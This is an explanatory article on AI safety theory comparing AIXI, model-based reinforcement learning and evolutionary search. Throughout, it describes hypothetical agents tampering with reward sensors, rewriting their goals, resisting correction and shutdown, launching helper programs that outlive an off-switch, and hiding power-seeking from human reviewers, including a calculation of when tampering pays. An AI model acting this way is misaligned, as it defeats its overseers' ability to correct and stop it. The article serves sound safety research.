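# Comparing the safety of AGI designs: AIXI-style agents, model-based reinforcement learning and evolutionary search

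## What the three designs are and what it means to compare their safety

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that equals or exceeds human ability across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Proposals for building one fall largely into three families. AIXI is a mathematical ideal of an agent that maximises reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns how its surroundings behave and uses that knowledge to plan. Evolutionary search produces many variants of a program, scores them, and builds the next variants from the best scorers. The families differ in where the system's goal is located, what can change that goal, and how the system responds when people try to correct it.

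Much safety planning considers only one way of building AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, assumes that the current paradigm for developing frontier systems will stay dominant for the foreseeable future. That is a reasonable working assumption, but it could fail. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists a paradigm shift as one of four routes by which AI could move past the human level. If the design changes, some safety arguments will still apply and others will not, and finding out which requires examining each design separately.

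### The loop, and a robot with a dirt sensor

When a robot cleans an office, the robot is the agent, and the office, with its furniture, people and dirt, is the environment. At each step the robot takes an action, such as rolling forward or lowering a brush, and receives an observation, such as a camera image. A sensor pointed at the floor measures dirt, and a short program turns the reading into a number, high for a clean floor and low for a dirty one. That number is the reward, and the program is the reward function. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods for finding behaviour that collects as much reward as possible over time.

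The robot's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) gives the most general definition, a function from the whole history of actions and perceptions to the next action. A real robot soon runs out of memory for the whole history. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the usual scheme, in which the agent keeps a compressed internal state, updates it with each observation, and uses it to choose its next action.

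The agent usually maximises a discounted sum of rewards. If the rewards at successive steps are r₁, r₂, r₃, …, the sum is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a reward of 1 counts for about 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and about 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent does better by finishing sooner. At γ = 0, the agent considers only its immediate reward. The discount factor matters for safety because an agent gains from resisting a switch-off only if it gives weight to the rewards it would collect afterwards.

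A value function and a world model also matter for planning. The value function, or critic, is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation or plan. The robot gets no reward for standing in a doorway, but the critic can rate the doorway highly because the robot can soon clean the room beyond. The world model predicts what will happen if the agent acts in a given way. With a good world model, the robot can work out, without trying it, that putting a wet mop in an electrical socket is dangerous.

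The office robot comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which used it to show how an ordinary task can go wrong. In their example, a robot rewarded for an office free of messes might disable its own vision, cover the messes with something it can't see through, or hide from people who could point out new ones.

Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designer did not intend. Suppose the robot sweeps all the dirt into the corridor. The sensor correctly reports that the office floor is clean, but the corridor is now filthy. Reward tampering, which older texts call wireheading, means raising the recorded reward by interfering with the process that produces it. The robot could tape over the sensor or rewrite the reward program so that it always returns the maximum. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement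 Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) treats these as separate problems. The tape corrupts the information that reaches the reward function, while the rewrite corrupts the function itself, and removing the incentive for one does not remove the incentive for the other.

Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward function is correct and nobody has tampered with it. In new situations, the system pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. If all the dirt in the training offices lay under desks, the cleaning robot may have learned to clean under desks. In a workshop, it would then clean expertly under every bench while sawdust piled up around the saw. Amodei and colleagues discuss the broader problem of distributional shift, in which a system meets conditions unlike those of its training. Misgeneralisation is the case in which the system stays competent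 but pursues the wrong goal.

The robot's processor sits in the same room as the bucket of water, so the loop's clean line between agent and environment is a simplification. An agent is embedded when its computation is part of the world it acts on, so that events in that world can alter the computation. Everitt and colleagues point out that reward tampering is one consequence of embeddedness, since people often count the reward process as part of the agent.

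### Where each family keeps its goal

AIXI is an idealized, extreme version of the loop. It starts with every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives exponentially more weight to the simpler ones. It revises the weights as observations arrive and picks the actions with the highest expected reward across all the environments. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent earns more reward on the weighted average, though others can earn more in some environments. AIXI is also incomputable, meaning that no program can calculate it exactly, however long it runs. Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, calls this its major drawback in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*.

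AIXI receives its goal from outside. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) describes a formal set-up in which the environment reads the agent's action from one tape and writes an observation and a reward on another. The reward is therefore an input, like a camera image, and AIXI has to infer what produces it. Anyone who controls that input controls what AIXI works towards, and AIXI itself may come to control it. AIXI is also incomputable but considers only computable environments, so its hypotheses cannot include itself. Genewein and colleagues note that it therefore cannot consider itself as embedded in the world.

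Researchers have built model-based reinforcement learning systems, including the well-known MuZero and Dreamer. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes model-based methods from model-free ones, which estimate values or adjust the policy without learning a model of the environment. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a stricter definition. The method must use a model, whether the designers supply it or the agent learns it, and must learn a value function or policy that applies across situations. Planning from scratch at every step would not qualify.

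In this design, a goal can be represented in both the reward function, which the designers write, and the value function, which the agent learns from the rewards it has received. *My AGI Threat Model*, an essay on how an AGI of this type might go wrong, ties the agent's goals at any moment to its current value function. The two functions can differ. A reward function may penalise dirt in the corridor, but a robot that has never dirtied a corridor has had no chance to learn this, and its value function may rate a plan to sweep everything out of the door quite highly. Correcting the reward function does not correct the value function until the agent has learned more.

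*Response to Blake Richards* argues that "architecture" should mean which parts a system has and what trains them, because these matter far more for danger than whether a network has 96 layers or 112. For example, errors in predicting sensory input train the world model, and errors in predicting reward train the critic.

Evolutionary search runs on a computer the three processes that evolution needs: replication, variation and selection. It copies a data structure, changes parts of the copies at random and keeps some of them. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, compare the usual method to horse breeding. The researcher writes a fitness function, which scores candidates automatically in place of a breeder's judgment. For a walking robot, the score might be the distance covered before a fall, and the search breeds from the controllers that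 got farthest. Some experiments have no fitness function and let digital organisms compete for processor time or storage, so nobody specifies a target.

The outer search is the process that looks for a program, and the inner system is the program it finds. The outer search uses the score to select programs, but the inner system need not represent that score. Similarly, natural selection favoured animals that reproduce without giving them reproduction as a conscious aim. A walking controller scored on distance can succeed with a pattern of joint movements and no concept of distance, and its score doesn't show what that pattern will do in other environments.

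The "goal" of a system can thus mean several different things. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues) gives the example of a maze. The system's internal goal may be to get out quickly, a competition may penalise squares it visits more than once, and its trainer may give hints about the shortest route. These criteria may agree well or badly, and an observer who watches only successful runs could easily miss the difference.

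### The questions to put to each design

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also complained that safety research usually studied one risk in one kind of agent, most often a reinforcement learner, and assumed that similar issues would arise in other kinds. Asking the same questions about every design is a way to check that assumption.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) mapped the connections among nine research agendas, some of them inferred from an institution's recent publications, and found that certain clusters of problems kept recurring. These were value specification (how to get an AGI to work towards the right goals), reliability (how to make it keep pursuing them), corrigibility (whether it will cooperate when people try to fix a mistake in its design), security, safe learning, intelligibility and the consequences for society. This list has held up better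 than the review's assumptions about what AGI would look like. Everitt, Lea and Hutter considered reinforcement learning the most promising framework for AGI, and they relied on AIXI as a formal stand-in for machines that nobody had built.

We can ask of any design whether its goal is stable, meaning that the system keeps the same goal as it learns, modifies itself or is replaced by new versions. It matters whether designers fixed the goal in code, whether it can drift without anyone's instruction, and who has the authority to change it. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues distinguish systems in which a fixed algorithm alters only learned weights or rules from systems that can rewrite any part of their own code. They also warn that a modification just before deployment can invalidate all earlier testing. A stable goal can still be the wrong one, as when a robot keeps pursuing a clean office at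 the corridor's expense.

The next question is whether people can oversee the system, which means observing it, correcting it and shutting it down. A switch on the robot's back makes it interruptible. Corrigibility also requires a disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people involved. Oversight also needs someone able to judge the behaviour, which takes time and effort. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, the robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper and put aside a stray phone, but it can't ask the staff about every object. Some designs deal with this by giving the agent a mentor, a trusted human or policy that takes control under specified conditions. For example, an experienced cleaner might take over whenever the robot meets a stain unlike any it has seen.

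Goal stability conflicts with oversight, because an agent that guards its goal against every change will also guard it against engineers trying to correct it. Everitt and colleagues therefore count preventing updates to the reward function as a form of tampering. Ideally, the goal would be protected from accidents and the agent's own interference but open to authorised correction, so a design needs some way to distinguish authorised changes from the others.

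The remaining question is whether the design fails by gaming, tampering, misgeneralisation or something specific to that design. The answer depends mostly on where the design puts the goal. If an agent takes its reward as an input, the concern is who controls that input. With a learned critic, the concern is what the critic has failed to learn, and with an evolved program, it is whether anyone knows what the program is pursuing.

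Some risks don't depend on the architecture. Any general learner could end up with a goal its makers did not intend, and almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, keeps its goal and acquires resources. The 2018 review by Everitt and colleagues calls these three aims convergent instrumental goals. It allows for exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals so that it will always honour contracts, because others will then be willing to deal with it.

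Claims of this kind are not specific to any design, so they apply to all of them only in general terms. An engineer who reads that "the system may resist shutdown" cannot tell from this which component to inspect. To act on the claim, someone has to work out what resistance would look like in a given design, how likely it is and what would prevent it. Even designs that share a risk may need different remedies. For example, changing how a planner evaluates its future does not help with an evolved controller that has no explicit plan.

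### What counts as evidence

The answers rest on evidence of unequal strength, and the literature often mixes the grades within a single argument.

In one respect, the strongest evidence is a theorem about an ideal agent. For example, an old argument holds that an agent should not want to change its own goal, because its future self would then achieve less by the agent's current standards. According to the 2018 review, Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved a version of this in 2016 under three assumptions. First, the agent uses a model and judges future scenarios by its current utility function (the measure of how good an outcome is). Second, it can predict how modifying itself would affect its later policy. Third, the reward function does not reward such modifications. Model-free agents break the first assumption. Q-learning, a standard method that behaves as if it will always act optimally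 in future, breaks the second. A learned reward function may break the third. The proof is sound, but applying it to a particular machine requires checking that these assumptions hold.

Formal results can also work in only one direction. Everitt and colleagues' work on tampering uses causal diagrams to find out whether an agent could gain reward by influencing some part of its surroundings. If no causal path runs from the agent's actions through that part to the reward, the agent has no incentive to influence that part, but if a path does exist, the diagram alone does not establish that the agent has the incentive.

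Experiments on built systems don't depend on assumptions about ideal agents, but it is harder to say how far their results generalise. The 2018 review cites a boat-racing agent, reported by Clark and Amodei in 2016, that went in circles and crashed into obstacles instead of winning the race because of a subtle error in its reward function. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes of digital evolution from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the anecdotes show that such surprises happen in many settings, but not how often.

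The weakest grade is argument from analogy. In experiments that Olds and Milner published in 1954, rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre pressed a button to stimulate it and forgot to eat and sleep. Everitt and colleagues list this case among their examples of tampering and correctly label it real. Whether it applies to an artificial agent depends on whether the agent chooses actions in a relevantly similar way, and a planner that evaluates each future with its present reward function may well not do so. An analogy like this is a good reason to seek stronger evidence by running an experiment or attempting a proof.

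## AIXI: what an ideal reward maximiser would do

AIXI's whole definition fits on one line, which makes it the easiest of the three designs to prove things about. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, define it as the policy with the highest expected reward in a weighted mixture of environments. Before the agent has done or seen anything, that policy is

π* = argmax_π Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν)

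The letter π stands for a policy, and "argmax" means that AIXI chooses the policy that makes the expression to its right largest. The letter ν stands for one possible environment. The sum covers roughly every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, starting with a low estimate and raising it towards the true value. V(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward that π would collect in environment ν. Leike and Hutter keep every reward between 0 and 1 and rescale the total, so V also lies between 0 and 1.

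The simplicity weights come from K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment ν. This is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies ν on a chosen universal Turing machine, meaning a machine that can run any program. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 20-bit description starts with 1,024 times the weight of one that needs 30 bits. After each observation, AIXI multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment gave to the observation, then rescales the weights. An environment that gave the observation zero probability drops to zero weight, while any two that gave it the same nonzero probability keep the same ratio of weights.

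That last property matters for safety. While running the office robot, AIXI might hold one hypothesis that reward depends on how clean the floor is, and another that it depends on the number the dirt sensor sends to the reward program. As long as nobody interferes with the sensor, both hypotheses give the same probability to everything the robot sees, so even months of cleaning don't change the ratio of their probabilities from the one set by the simplicity weights. The robot could distinguish them only by interfering with the sensor and seeing what happened to its reward.

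### Tampering with the reward

In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau formally modelled this kind of interference by placing a "delusion box" between an AIXI-like agent and its environment. The agent can program the box to replace any observation or reward before the agent receives it. A reinforcement learner programs the box to deliver the maximum reward. After that, only damage to itself or the setup could reduce its reward, so it behaves like an agent whose only task is to survive. Ring and Orseau found that an agent built to seek knowledge has no reason to use the box, because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself.

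The delusion box makes tampering available from the start. An agent in an ordinary office would have to look for an opportunity to tamper and could not be sure that doing so would increase its reward. A made-up example shows why it might try anyway. Suppose the agent has 100 steps left and assigns probability 0.8 to the hypothesis that reward follows the recorded signal and 0.2 to the hypothesis that it follows the real task. Doing the task gives a reward of 0.9 per step under either hypothesis. Tampering gives 1 per step if reward follows the signal and 0 if it follows the task.

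If the agent never tampers, it collects a total reward of 90. If it tampers once and then keeps whichever behaviour works better, it collects 100 under the signal hypothesis. Under the task hypothesis, it loses one step of reward and collects 99 × 0.9 = 89.1. The expected total from tampering once is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 89.1 = 97.82, well above 90. Tampering once has the higher expected total whenever the probability of the signal hypothesis is above 0.9/10.9, or about 8.3%.

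This calculation assumes that tampering is reversible. If the agent could never undo it, the expected total from tampering would be 80, and the agent would stick to the task unless it was more than 90% sure of the signal hypothesis. The threshold also falls as the horizon lengthens. For a reversible experiment, it is about 47% with ten steps left and below 1% with a thousand. The example also leaves out anyone who might notice the tampering and stop it.

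Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne address that omission in a 2022 article in *AI Magazine*, "Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward". People who restore the sensor take away the agent's reward, so an agent that has learned to control its reward gains by making sure that nobody can interrupt it. In a version for general readers on the technology news site The Decoder, they conclude that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would probably be incompatible with human survival. Cohen later restated the argument's six assumptions and defended each in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

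1. A sufficiently advanced agent generates hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a person does. AIXI meets this condition by definition. For a trained agent, the main objection is that training with reward need not produce an agent that aims at reward. Most people don't try to maximise dopamine, after all. A commenter on the essay gave the example of a monk who knows that narcotics would feel better than any meditation and declines them because they would change what he cares about. Cohen replies with an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each. To play well it must find out what produces reward and then do that. He adds that people have innate drives, so their indifference to dopamine tells us little about an agent that learned everything from reward. His reply is convincing for agents that must keep learning new tasks from their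 rewards, and less so for others.

2. An agent planning under uncertainty understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them. Here the objection is that designers can build capable agents that don't. They can penalise an agent for departing from human behaviour, or make it act on pessimistic estimates, as some AIXI variants with a mentor do. Cohen takes this seriously. On figures that he deliberately skews towards optimism, he gives a 40% chance that the assumption fails in at least 40% of the very advanced agents that careless builders run. He expects the tie to human behaviour to become less useful once agents far surpass people.

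3. The agent has no large built-in bias against the hypothesis that reward follows the physical signal. An agent that has only ever seen chessboards is a good counterexample. "Reward comes from winning at chess" is a much shorter description of its world than one that includes the Earth, a computer and a memory cell that records the result. Cohen accepts the example but thinks it won't extend to agents that do economically useful work, which mostly have to model the real world. Builders may also start from pre-trained world models that already cover computers.

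4. An experiment that would separate the two hypotheses is possible, and it is cheap on both of them. A short horizon is the obvious way to break this assumption, as the arithmetic above shows. An agent that has stopped learning can't run the experiment at all. Cohen accepts both points, but he doubts that many developers would give up long-term planning or continual learning without a specific reason to.

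5. If we can't conceive of a theoretical argument that rules an achievement out, an agent with enough available actions can probably achieve it. This moves from our ignorance to a claim about what is possible, and the inference fails wherever someone can supply the missing argument. Cohen has tried to supply one himself. In his design for a "boxed" agent, the agent and its operator stay sealed in a room for the length of an episode, and tripwires end the episode if anything threatens the seal.

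6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in a contest, if winning is possible. One can accept this and still doubt that anybody will ever build an agent so advanced. Cohen makes no such claim about systems at merely human level. By "dangerously advanced" he means capable of taking over the infrastructure that people would need in order to stop it.

These assumptions are plausible generalisations, and the argument from them is not a theorem about AIXI. Designers can block the argument by making any one of the assumptions false, so it gives them a list of places to intervene. Cohen also estimates the chance of catastrophe at 39% or more. He gets this figure by subtracting optimistic chances of survival from 100%: 48% that people prevent such agents, 3% that fewer than ten careless parties ever run one, and 10% that at least one assumption fails in every such agent.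 These are one researcher's credences, and someone who rejects them can still accept the conditional argument.

Cohen is also sceptical of having a person approve every action. An agent trying to gain power unnoticed must already choose actions that look innocent, so a reviewer who blocks suspicious ones adds little. His reasoning applies to an agent far more capable than its reviewer, but a reviewer would catch a weaker agent that taped over a sensor in plain view.

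### Rewriting its own goal

An agent might change its goal instead of tampering with its sensor. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) examine this in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, using an agent that chooses at every step both an action in the world and the policy or utility function it will use next. They deliberately exaggerate its power by letting it make any modification at any time. If such an agent leaves its goal alone, one with fewer opportunities to modify itself will too.

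In one example, a chess agent earns reward for legal moves and wins, and it sends its moves as text. A bug in the interface lets it send a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether the agent sends the command depends on how it values the future. Everitt and colleagues, who give this example, distinguish three kinds of value function by which utility function scores a future situation and which policy the agent assumes it will be following by then.

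| Value function | Utility function that scores the future | Policy assumed for later actions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Current or future | Seeks to rewrite its goal |
| Ignorant | The current one | The current one | Indifferent to rewriting |
| Realistic | The current one | The one it will really have then | Keeps its goal and resists correction |

A hedonistic chess agent sends the command because the new utility function will score every later situation at 1, however the agent plays. Its discounted total is then 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible value, which is 100 at γ = 0.99. Everitt and colleagues consider this the most troubling of the failures, because in the worst case the agent then tries only to survive so that it keeps getting the new scores, and it may be hard to stop. They also allow for a milder outcome in which the agent is indifferent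 to being shut down.

An ignorant agent scores the future by its current goal but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever it does to itself. Its calculations therefore ignore how sending the command would change its behaviour, and it may send it by accident. Everitt and colleagues also count physical damage as self-modification, so a Mars rover that drives into a rock and breaks its computer is an example of accidental self-modification. They note that agents are typically ignorant if they are designed on the assumption that their actions can never affect them. AIXI fits this description because it cannot represent itself among its hypotheses.

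Only the realistic value function preserves the goal. A realistic chess agent predicts that, after the command, its future self would be satisfied with any move and would play badly. It scores that future by its present goal of winning, finds it worse than the alternative, and does not send the command. The proof applies this reasoning at every step. If the present policy is optimal under the original utility function, any successor that would do worse under that function lowers the present expected value, so the agent won't choose it. The agent can still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, as long as the new version does equally well by the old goal.

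Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a weaker conclusion. It proved that an agent whose utility function already prevents it from deluding itself won't switch to one that permits delusion, but it assumed that the agent modifies itself only when it expects a strict gain. The 2016 theorem removes that condition. The agent may break ties in any way, and every optimal policy still makes only harmless changes.

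The theorem requires an agent that can predict the effects of its modifications, and it has two other limits that matter for safety. It covers only the sequence of actions that the agent takes, so a modified policy could be terrible in situations the agent never expects to reach. It also protects the utility function but not the evidence that feeds into it. The realistic chess agent does not change its goal, but the proof does not rule out the agent hacking the chess program so that the screen shows a win.

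Because a realistic agent protects its utility function, it will also resist designers who try to correct a wrong one, which brings back the conflict with oversight. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent meant to learn its goal gradually may modify itself to stop learning, making its provisional goal permanent. An agent that explores at random may remove the exploration, because exploring usually lowers its expected utility by its current estimates. In each case, the agent protects an initial utility function that leaves out something the designers wanted.

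### Being switched off

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong asked in 2016 how an operator could occasionally take control of a learning agent without teaching it to avoid or seek interruptions. They call an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, it comes to act as though no interruption would ever happen. Q-learning already has this property because it updates its estimates using the best available next action, even when the operator has forced a different one, so interruptions don't bias what it learns. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, learns from the action actually taken, so interruptions do bias what it learns, but Orseau and Armstrong show that a small change fixes this. They also prove that designers can make an ideal, incomputable agent safely interruptible in deterministic computable environments.

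The guarantee covers what the agent learns from interruptions, but not the processes it starts beforehand. Cohen makes this point about a similar design, in which the agent plans as if nobody could press its off-button. Such an agent has no reason to guard the button, but it may still launch a helper program to secure its reward, perhaps in case it loses its network connection. The helper will keep running after the operator presses the button.

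An interrupted agent resumes running later, but a permanently shut-down agent does not. AIXI's formula also determines how the agent values permanent shutdown, although nobody designed it to. Some programs stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance, so AIXI has to include environments whose probabilities for the next observation add up to less than 1. For example, an environment might give the next observation a 60% chance of being "clean floor" and a 30% chance of being "dirty floor", and leave 10% unassigned. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose interpreting the missing probability, here 10%, as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it receives no further observations and takes no further actions.

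They prove that, for an agent that maximises value, this kind of death is equivalent to entering a state it can never leave, where every reward is 0. The equivalence holds because missing rewards add nothing to the agent's sum of rewards. The agent's design doesn't specify the 0.

Whether the agent avoids death depends on the range of rewards. Suppose the robot earns 0.5 a step while it runs. Death is worth 0, so the robot avoids it. Now suppose the designers subtract 1 from every reward, so that the robot earns −0.5 a step. In standard reinforcement learning, such a shift makes no difference to behaviour, and here it doesn't change the ranking of any two ways of staying alive. But death is still worth 0, which is now better than every alternative. Martin and colleagues prove that AIμ, a version of AIXI that knows the true environment, avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death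 when rewards are non-negative, and takes such an action whenever one exists when rewards are negative.

They suggest that this could serve as a tripwire. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough to find a way, and nobody would have to specify or enforce a condition that it must not violate. They call the idea tentative and say that such an agent would itself be a safety risk. An agent that wants to destroy itself has an incentive to use any available method, and the theorem does not imply that it would prefer one that avoids damage to its surroundings.

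AIXI has to estimate its own chance of dying, and Martin and colleagues found that this estimate has a bias that experience cannot correct, because AIXI can observe only histories in which it has survived. Suppose the true environment kills AIXI with probability 10% at each step, and AIXI initially gives equal weight to this environment and to a safe one that is otherwise identical. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous environment by 0.9, so after 50 steps they are roughly 1 to 194. Only AIXI's own death could count as evidence for the dangerous environment, and it cannot learn from that. In the limit, AIXI's estimate of the risk along its actual path goes to zero whatever the true risk is.

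If AIXI never takes a risk, however, its belief in that risk persists. Martin and colleagues describe an environment in which one action is always safe and another leads over a cliff. An AIXI that always takes the safe action gets no evidence about whether the cliff is deadly, so it continues to treat the cliff as possibly deadly. This combination is awkward for an overseer because an agent that has run for a long time under a real but unused threat of shutdown may come to treat that threat as negligible, while still giving weight to shutdowns it has always avoided.

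All of this depends on treating missing probability as death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument for that interpretation. An environment program that stops producing predictions may just be a poor predictor, in which case the missing probability represents ignorance about what comes next. They extend AIXI to maximise any continuous utility function over whole histories of actions and observations, not only reward. Continuity means, roughly, that events in the very distant future make very little difference to utility. They do this partly because AIXI's pursuit of reward would arguably lead it to seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose. A designer using the extended version has to decide explicitly what utility to assign to a history that stops.

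To handle ignorance, Wyeth and Hutter replace the single probability distribution with the set of all distributions that fill in the missing part, and value each policy by the worst of them. They calculate this value with the Choquet integral, a form of averaging that still works when probabilities don't add up to 1. If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst way to fill in the missing part is with rewards of 0 for ever, so the two readings agree and the new method gives AIXI's ordinary value function.

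In other cases, the death and ignorance readings lead to different choices. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 safely gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction first. A reward at step t is weighted by 2^(−t). On the death reading, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3 and always taking action 1 is worth 1, so the agent chooses action 1. On the ignorance reading, the agent assumes the worst after a gap, which here is a reward of 1 at every step because the environment has no lower reward. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent chooses it instead.

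The same definition also removes the reversal that Martin and colleagues found. If rewards run from −1 to 0, the worst continuation is a reward of −1 for ever, and an agent that assumes this continuation wherever probability is missing will avoid those gaps instead of seeking them. The theorems about self-destruction are correct, but they depend on a convention about missing probability, and the designers of a practical system could choose a different one. Wyeth and Hutter show that pessimism has a computational advantage, because a program can approximate the resulting values from below. They don't claim that it is the right choice, and they leave open whether there is a better-justified way to redistribute the missing probability.

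### Why the reward does not settle what AIXI does

The arguments about tampering and shutdown assume that AIXI learns what its environment is like and then exploits it. Whether it learns enough depends on the simplicity weights, which depend on the universal Turing machine used to measure program length. For pure prediction, the choice of machine hardly matters, because switching machines changes the number of mistakes in predicting a computable sequence by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such guarantee.

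Leike and Hutter's main example is the "dogmatic prior". For any computable policy, such as cleaning one room in ten and otherwise standing still, they construct an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows that policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent deviates. They call this outcome hell. They then combine this environment with the ordinary mixture in the proportion 1 to ε, where ε is small. The result is still a legitimate prior because every environment in the class keeps some positive weight.

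With ε = 0.05, the punishing environment has about 95% of the weight and the ordinary mixture about 5%. Both make identical predictions while the robot follows the lazy policy, so these weights never change. If the robot deviates, it expects a reward of 0 from the punishing environment and at most 1 from the ordinary mixture, which gives a weighted total of at most 0.048. The robot will therefore follow the lazy policy as long as that policy's expected reward is above 0.05. It could discover that no punishment follows by cleaning a second room, but it calculates that the risk is never worth taking.

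The reward function is unchanged in this example, and AIXI still maximises expected reward without error. Legg-Hutter intelligence averages an agent's reward across all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior scores arbitrarily close to the minimum when the measure uses a different universal machine. They also show that some universal machine gives the policy "do nothing" a score close to the maximum. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic AIXI can end up predicting only every third bit correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin.

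A second construction, the "indifference prior", applies to an agent that maximises reward over only a fixed number of steps. It scrambles the relation between actions and outcomes so that every policy has the same expected reward, and the agent's actions depend entirely on how it breaks ties. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a "Gödel prior" that prevents AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computation, from acting at all.

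Leike and Hutter agree that these priors are unnatural, and one could object that nobody would use the contrived machines behind them, but ruling them out in general has proved difficult. An obvious test is whether the chosen machine and a standard reference machine can simulate each other with short programs. The machine behind the dogmatic prior easily passes half of this test, since at ε = 0.05 it needs only about five extra bits to simulate the reference machine. In the other direction, the length of the program grows with the complexity of the policy that the prior enforces, but a lazy policy can be very simple. The test also requires somebody to choose the reference machine.

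AIXI's proven optimality does not settle the matter either. AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class of environments includes all computable ones, because for any policy one can construct environments that reward it and punish other policies. Hutter had already noted in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that no universal agent, including AIXI, can in general come to perform as well as one that knew its environment from the start.

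The tampering argument depends on the prior. Cohen's third assumption is that the agent has no large bias against the signal hypothesis. A dogmatic prior can violate this assumption, and an AIXI convinced that interfering with its sensor leads to hell would never run the experiment. To use such a prior deliberately, designers would first need a computable policy that they trusted in every situation, and an AIXI that merely copied it would add little. A less extreme bias might prevent tampering, but it might equally prevent the agent from finding out that some ordinary action is harmful.

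The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than its own calculations recommend. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) endorses this after reviewing the evidence that a bad prior can keep AIXI from ever acting optimally. The paper's example is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its weight, and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the optimum regardless of the universal machine, but only because it sometimes takes actions that it rates as very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. An office robot that explored this way would eventually put the wet mop in the socket and tape over the sensor.

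## Computable approximations of AIXI

AIXI's average over all computable environments is incomputable, and its search through possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) presented MC-AIXI-CTW as the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. The agent replaces the average with context-tree weighting and the full search with Monte Carlo tree search, and both methods run on an ordinary workstation.

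### How MC-AIXI-CTW learns and plans

The agent encodes its history of actions, observations and rewards as a string of bits, and it learns to predict the observation and reward bits. Its hypotheses are prediction suffix trees, which sort situations by their most recent bits. One leaf of a tree might cover every case where the last bit was 0 and the one before it was 1. Each leaf records how many zeros and ones have come next in the cases it covers. After *a* zeros and *b* ones, it assigns a probability of (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1) to the next bit being 1. After three zeros and a single one, for example, the probability is 1.5/5, or 0.3.

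Context-tree weighting averages the predictions of all trees up to a chosen depth D. Each tree starts with a weight of 2^(−Γ), where Γ is the length in bits of a code for the tree's shape. Γ plays the role that Kolmogorov complexity plays in AIXI, but it is computable. The number of trees grows roughly as 2^(2^D), which is too many to evaluate one by one, but the algorithm uses the parts that trees share to update the whole average in time proportional to D.

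To plan, the agent samples imagined futures from this model. In its largest test, a version of Pacman, one step of history takes 26 bits, so a full search four steps ahead could involve 2^104 branches, or about 2 × 10^31. MC-AIXI-CTW typically ran 500 simulations per move instead. Each simulation works down a tree of futures that the agent has already sampled, and at each point h it picks the action a with the highest value of

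V̂(ha)/(m(β − α)) + C·√(log T(h)/T(ha))

V̂(ha) is the average total reward that earlier simulations received after taking a. Dividing it by m(β − α), where m is the number of steps left and rewards lie between α and β, puts it on a common scale. The second term is a bonus for actions that have been tried less often. T(h) counts the simulations that have reached h, T(ha) counts those that then took a, and C sets the size of the bonus. When a simulation reaches a point outside the tree, it adds a new node, plays random actions up to the horizon, and updates the averages along its path. As the number of simulations grows, the estimates converge to those of the full search.

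AIXI needs no separate rule for exploring because, as Genewein and colleagues explain, its planning implicitly settles the trade-off between exploring and collecting reward. MC-AIXI-CTW can do this only within its short horizon, so Veness and colleagues also made it act at random some of the time. In Pacman, the chance of a random action at step t was 0.9999 × 0.99999^t, which is still about 37% after 100,000 steps.

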